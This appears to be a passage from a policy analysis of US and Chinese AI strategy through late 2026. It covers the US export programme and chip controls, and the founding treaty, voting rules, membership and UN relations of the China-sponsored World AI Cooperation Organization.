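China looks much less cautious in this comparison. The policy addresses security in a single item near the end, which covers opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the policy, said the drafters agreed that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk. The State Council also wants breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, much as the White House wants to rebuild American chip manufacturing. Both governments accept some job losses in exchange for growth, though ChinaTalk thinks the Chinese policy is more aggressive about replacing workers.

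ChinaTalk counts 24 uses of "national security" in the US plan and one in AI Plus, which doesn't mention the military. These counts reflect only what each government chose to publish, and China's armed forces certainly have plans for AI. ChinaTalk also considers the American treatment of cybersecurity far more mature.

AI Plus gives Chinese ministries the same message as the Action Plan about using the UN as the main channel and helping the Global South. Mok, a researcher at Stanford, reads the Action Plan as a charm offensive aimed at foreign audiences. Repeating the message to ministries at home makes the offer more credible as policy, though it still has no budget.

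### Competing readings

China's case begins with access. *Toward a Shared Future*, from the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called AI "a global public good" and said China would work with all countries to develop it openly and inclusively. On this view, poorer countries should not have to join a bloc to get the technology, and respect for sovereignty lets each of them choose its own path. This view also makes the UN the natural place to settle common rules, because nearly every state belongs to it. *A new paradigm*, Liu's (2025) commentary in China Daily, praises the Action Plan as a forward-looking framework with a governance philosophy, institutions and practical steps.

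The argument about access is strong, especially against a US plan that ties exports to an alliance. It would be stronger if China had said which technologies it considers too sensitive to share.

Some American analysts think China uses the language of sovereignty to hide a different aim. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Graham Brookie writes that China ultimately wants to replace the international order, in which companies and civil society have a voice, with one centred on state control. Konstantinos Komaitis argues that China uses UN bodies to steer AI governance towards that model. Their colleague Iria Puyosa adds that "orderly" data flows often mean keeping data under state control, and that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America fear the surveillance this could allow.

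The Action Plan's wording only partly supports this reading. The plan lists national sovereignty among its principles, but it also gives industry a role in technical standards, invites companies and researchers into its dialogues, and supports the standards bodies ISO and IEC as well as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). China's record is better evidence for the reading. Mok describes decades of Chinese efforts to move internet governance away from a system that no group of states dominates. That record is a good reason for suspicion, but a government can oppose American control of AI without wanting to copy China's censorship.

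Other analysts put more of the blame on Washington. Kenton Thibaut, also at the Atlantic Council, welcomes the aim of countering China in international bodies but doubts that a State Department facing deep staff cuts can do it. China, by contrast, has combined technology sales with years of diplomacy, and Chinese companies such as Huawei already offer governments ready-made AI systems, often with finance and training. Trisha Ray argues that the White House underestimates the power to decide what international bodies do and don't discuss. Cameron Kerry of Brookings thinks the export push "adds fuel to the sovereign AI fire", encouraging other countries' efforts to depend less on foreign AI.

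This criticism fits the US plan well. The plan calls for allies to adopt American technology and controls but gives few reasons why a government with other options would agree. Good products may be enough for some buyers, but they will not win many votes on standards or rules, where a small country's vote can count as much as a large one's.

Mark Scott, another Atlantic Council fellow, sees some room for cooperation. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and both plans call for better datasets and more energy infrastructure. Scott suggests sharing datasets in public health and biotechnology and exchanging lessons about power grids. The data proposal looks difficult because the US plan calls high-quality data a "national strategic asset" and says adversaries have collected more of it. Sharing testing methods may be a better place to start, since each country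 could use them without handing over its models.

*The AI Action Plans* goes further and argues that the two strategies are converging. Both governments want faster adoption at home, state support for exports and open models, and risk management that doesn't slow development. The argument is persuasive on domestic policy, especially given AI Plus, but less so on international rules, where the two governments still disagree about who should make them.

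### American policy since July 2025

The export programme took longer to start than the 90-day deadline implied. On 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose full-stack packages and excluded Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). It received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November, the department selected the first 33 groups. By then the government had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

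Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that selected packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for single deals without offering the full stack. This may suit countries that want American chips or models but don't want to depend on one supplier for everything.

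In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the government might simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the companies selected, may not need much help, for example, because it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The number of applications shows interest among American sellers, but new contracts with governments that would otherwise have bought Chinese systems would be better evidence of success.

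Soon after the US plan called for tighter chip controls, the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. China discouraged companies from buying it, alleging that it contained tracking and remote shutdown features. The US plan had recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips, which made the suspicion understandable but didn't prove it.

On 16 November 2026, the day it chose the export groups, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip exports. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule restricts chip supplies to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Suppliers and data centres must also investigate whether customers have owners in those countries, since Chinese companies could otherwise train models on American chips abroad.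 Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. The department put the rule in place without the usual notice and public comment.

The two decisions made that day conflict. The export programme offers faster reviews to selected packages, but the new licences make American chips harder to buy in five countries where Chinese suppliers want to sell. The White House had warned in 2025 that countries unable to get American AI would turn to America's rivals. Malaysia, where a local company already uses Chinese AI chips, will be an early test of that warning.

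American policy towards the UN was also inconsistent in the first weeks after the plan. The United States had recently withdrawn from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, but Rubio endorsed Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American head of the ITU, for a second term, and did so a year earlier than usual. Mok takes the early endorsement as a sign that the administration understood the ITU's importance for AI, since the agency had published more than 150 AI-related standards.

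In 2026, the administration promoted smaller groupings outside the UN. In June it announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica, a US-led AI consortium (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). These groupings follow the US plan's preference for an alliance of chosen partners, and they leave China more room to present itself as the UN's main supporter on AI.

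## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to treaty

China took just under a year to turn Li Qiang's proposal into a treaty. Xi Jinping endorsed the organisation on 1 November 2025 at APEC, the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, in Gyeongju, South Korea. By June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, representatives of 29 states signed the founding treaty (the Agreement) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. The next day, at WAIC, Xi announced the creation of WAICO.

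### Signatures and ratification

Eight more states signed within about two weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats posted to China represented the other six.

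SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards, listed 37 WAICO members on 7 August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Another state had apparently signed after SESEC published its list, but the ministry's November statement did not name it.

On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the Agreement. Its one-sentence decision, published by Xinhua, attaches no conditions. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said, in remarks carried by Xinhua, that China was the first country to approve the treaty and would keep working to get the organisation operating.

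The Agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. If China was the first to ratify, at least two more were still needed on 9 November, and the treaty was almost certainly not yet in force. The 38 "founding members" are therefore signatories. Signing a treaty of this kind shows that a state intends to join, but the state normally takes on the duties of membership only when it ratifies, and some signatories never ratify.

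### What the Agreement provides

In a blog post, Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through the Agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to everyone, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development through cooperation, to narrow the AI divide, and to deal collectively with AI's risks.

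Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it has no role in military uses. The line will be hard to draw for general-purpose models, which armed forces can use as easily as hospitals can. The same article lists what the organisation will do:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand for AI among members;
- cooperate on capacity building;
- align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and help their systems work together;
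- support joint research and open source;
- promote global AI governance and "convergence" with the UN process;
- work with other international organisations.

WAICO's two organs are a Council of all members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council meets in plenary every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". According to Magliveras, the Agreement does not further define the chairperson's powers, and the Council will presumably do so in its rules of procedure. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC reported that WAICO's leadership was still undecided in August.

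Members pay annual contributions under Article 9. The Council sets them on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten classes plus one for the least developed. WAICO may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. China has by far the largest economy among the signatories and would presumably pay the most.

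Besides contributions from its members, WAICO may accept funds from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and it may earn revenue from its own projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could therefore help pay for a training centre that teaches people to use its products. The members would have to decide whether this distorted WAICO's purposes, and the Agreement does not appear to give them a test for deciding.

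Membership is open to every state. Article 10 sets no criteria, and the Council approves applications. To leave, a member must give at least a year's written notice, and it still owes whatever it has not paid.

### How the Council votes

The Council can take a decision only if at least two-thirds of all members attend. The members first try to reach consensus. If they cannot do so "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it. In international practice, a member that abstains usually doesn't count as voting.

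| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes to pass if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures in two cases. He writes that any 13 of the original 29 signatories could pass a decision. But 13 is only 65% of 20, just short of two-thirds, so 13 votes are enough only if at least one of the 20 members present abstains. He also writes that if WAICO begins with three members, a decision could pass with one vote in favour. Two members would make a quorum, but one vote would be only half, so it would be enough only if the other member abstained.

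Magliveras's underlying concern still holds. The Agreement can enter into force with three ratifications, and two states could then run an organisation intended for dozens of states. He thinks the threshold is low so that work can begin early, and that WAICO's future would be in doubt if few others followed.

The first Council will presumably adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, decide what each member pays, and give the Secretariat its first instructions. China will very likely sit on that Council, and states that ratify two years later will find most of these decisions already made. They could change them only by consensus or with a two-thirds majority. A small country that cares about how WAICO works therefore has a good reason to ratify soon.

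Once most signatories have ratified, China's formal power will be modest. Magliveras describes no veto or extra votes for China. If all 38 members vote, it would need 25 other votes to pass a proposal and 12 to block one.

### What WAICO can require of its members

The organization can require members to pay their contributions. Beyond that, its functions under Article 3 are to match, align, promote and cooperate. They do not include inspecting laboratories, collecting accident reports, testing models before release or penalising members.

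Magliveras sees more potential here, suggesting that WAICO could produce binding rules on AI, in the form of principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. This seems unlikely given the powers he describes. International organisations can generally bind their members only where the founding treaty lets them, and under a mandate to "align and coordinate" rules, members would still have to negotiate them. Members could agree on a common standard and write it into their own laws, but the obligation would then come from each government, which could later repeal it.

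Xinhua has also reported that WAICO will place no unnecessary constraints on its members' AI development. This can be read as allowing any safety rule that members consider necessary, and few governments would call a ban on helping terrorists make a pathogen unnecessary. But members will try to decide by consensus what is necessary, which gives the most reluctant government a lot of influence. The wording makes it easier to argue against a rule than for one, which would be particularly useful to a government that regards slow development as the bigger danger, as some of the drafters of China's AI Plus policy did.

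A rule for the most capable models would also apply almost entirely to China, the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier. SESEC describes the technological capabilities of most members as limited. China could limit its own developers without WAICO, and a WAICO rule would not cover the American companies that make the strongest models. WAICO is therefore a poor place to settle frontier safety unless the United States takes part or reaches a separate agreement with China.

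WAICO could do more for the safety of AI in ordinary use. A health ministry in Zambia or Laos that buys a diagnostic system may have nobody who can check that it works on local patients. Shared tests, model contracts and trained evaluators would help, all of which fit within capacity building and aligning standards. But the Agreement does not oblige WAICO to provide any of these, and the supply-and-demand platform could just as well become a catalogue of untested products.

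### Who joined and who stayed out

The 37 states on SESEC's list are mostly in Asia (16) and Africa (13). Besides China, the Asian group includes Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran, Vietnam, Malaysia and four Central Asian republics. The African members include South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria. Another five states are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Brazil is by far the largest of these. The three European members are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia.

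The signatories are a more varied group than China's closest partners. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under American sanctions and have few other sources of advanced technology. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa have more choice, so their signatures are stronger evidence of the offer's appeal. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries that now need new licences for advanced American chips, had already signed the Agreement. The lic­ence requirement will probably make Chinese suppliers more attractive to them.

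The 37 members have about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world's population, based on a sum of rough current figures. More than 1.4 billion of them live in China. The members' share of the world's land is similar if Antarctica is left out. SESEC relays an estimate by a Chinese government-linked centre for technology exchange that puts both shares at nearly half, which is too high. The unnamed 38th member cannot make up the difference in population, since India is the only country outside the group with enough people to do so.

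India's absence is also the most awkward one for China, because WAICO claims to answer the call of the Global South and India is the largest country in it. The most likely explanations are the two countries' long border dispute and India's own ambition to lead developing countries on AI, but these are inferences from India's general policy towards China, and India has not given them as reasons for staying out. Its absence also counts against the idea, which Magliveras mentions, that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which also belong to BRICS, are not on SESEC's list either.

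The United States was never likely to sign, because a Chinese-sponsored organisation in Shanghai is close to what American diplomats were supposed to counter under the US plan.

No EU state is on the list. Magliveras suggests that some states will never be interested because they already have binding rules, citing the EU's AI Act of 2024. This is his inference, and it explains only part of their absence. The AI Act has not kept EU states out of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group linked to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich market economies. Distrust of China, the new organisation's sponsor, and of some of the organisation's members is probably at least as important. States can also belong to GPAI and sign the Agreement, as Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have done.

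### Chinese control and Chinese standards

Critics mainly worry that WAICO will be international in form but Chinese in practice. Magliveras calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state". China proposed and hosts the organisation, was the first to ratify its treaty, and will supply much of the technology. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad, and says it is still unclear whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards.

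Chinese officials reply that existing arrangements are worse. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in a commentary on the ratification that AI governance is badly fragmented, lags behind the technology and seriously under-represents developing countries. Guo presents WAICO as a body built through consultation and focused on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the 2026 conference and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

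The complaint about representation is fair. Lesotho and Togo are not members of GPAI, but in the Council they will each have the same vote as China. Equal votes will not give them equal influence, though, because at first China will have far more people than any other member who can draft documents, staff the Secretariat, and know enough about AI to notice what is missing from a proposal. The nationality of the Secretariat's head and senior staff will be an early sign of how much control China means to share.

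Chinese influence could grow through technical standards without any vote. Suppose a member uses WAICO's platform to get a data centre from a Chinese supplier. Local engineers then train on Chinese chips and software, local companies write programs that run on them, and later purchases have to be compatible. When the Council later discusses a common standard, the Chinese one will already be in use and will cost the least to adopt. American companies benefit from the same process wherever their products came first, and the American export programme openly aims for it.

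Whether this harms the buyers depends largely on how WAICO handles interoperability, which is one of its functions. A standard that lets a ministry run the same program on Chinese or American hardware would make it easier to change suppliers, while one that only Chinese products meet would make it harder. The Action Plan favored the more open approach by leaving technical standards to bodies such as the ITU and ISO, but the Agreement also gives WAICO a role in them.

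### WAICO and the United Nations

In 2025 the deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu promised that WAICO would complement the UN, and China has since emphasized that promise more. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO as of 2026. Two, capacity building and matching supply with demand, were already among Ma's goals. The third is to help the UN play a better role, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact. It replaces Ma's goal of aligning national rules and standards.

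The change is partly presentational, because Article 3 still includes the alignment of rules and standards among the functions. But it may have made signing easier for governments that did not want to seem to be abandoning the UN.

In his speech at the 2026 conference, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table." China can reasonably claim this as an endorsement, which his presence at the signing strengthened. But his principle favours the UN over WAICO, since nearly every state has a seat at the UN and only about a fifth have signed the Agreement.

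Some analysts expect WAICO to influence the UN from outside. Magliveras cites Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, who suggests in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (May 2026) that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. Magliveras also asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance if WAICO had produced its own rules, and whether its work would become a cornerstone of any legal text that the UN's scientific panel drafted.

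The second possibility is remote, because the panel assesses evidence and does not recommend policy. The first is quite realistic. Though far from a majority, thirty-eight states arriving at the Dialogue with an agreed text would have an advantage over governments still working out their positions. EU members coordinate in much the same way at the UN. Such coordination would become a problem if WAICO's members settled matters in Shanghai and then treated the Dialogue as a formality. The Agreement refers to "convergence" with the UN process but does not specify which side should move towards the other.

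Magliveras criticizes the UN more harshly than China. He thinks the UN should have taken on global regulation of AI, calls it "in tatters", and is not surprised that newcomers will try to take over the role. His criticism of the UN's record is partly justified, since its AI bodies cannot make binding rules and he knows of no talks there on an AI treaty. But WAICO has not shown that it can do better. In early November 2026, it had a headquarters city and a treaty that one signatory was known to have approved, but it had not yet held the Council meeting that would give it a budget.
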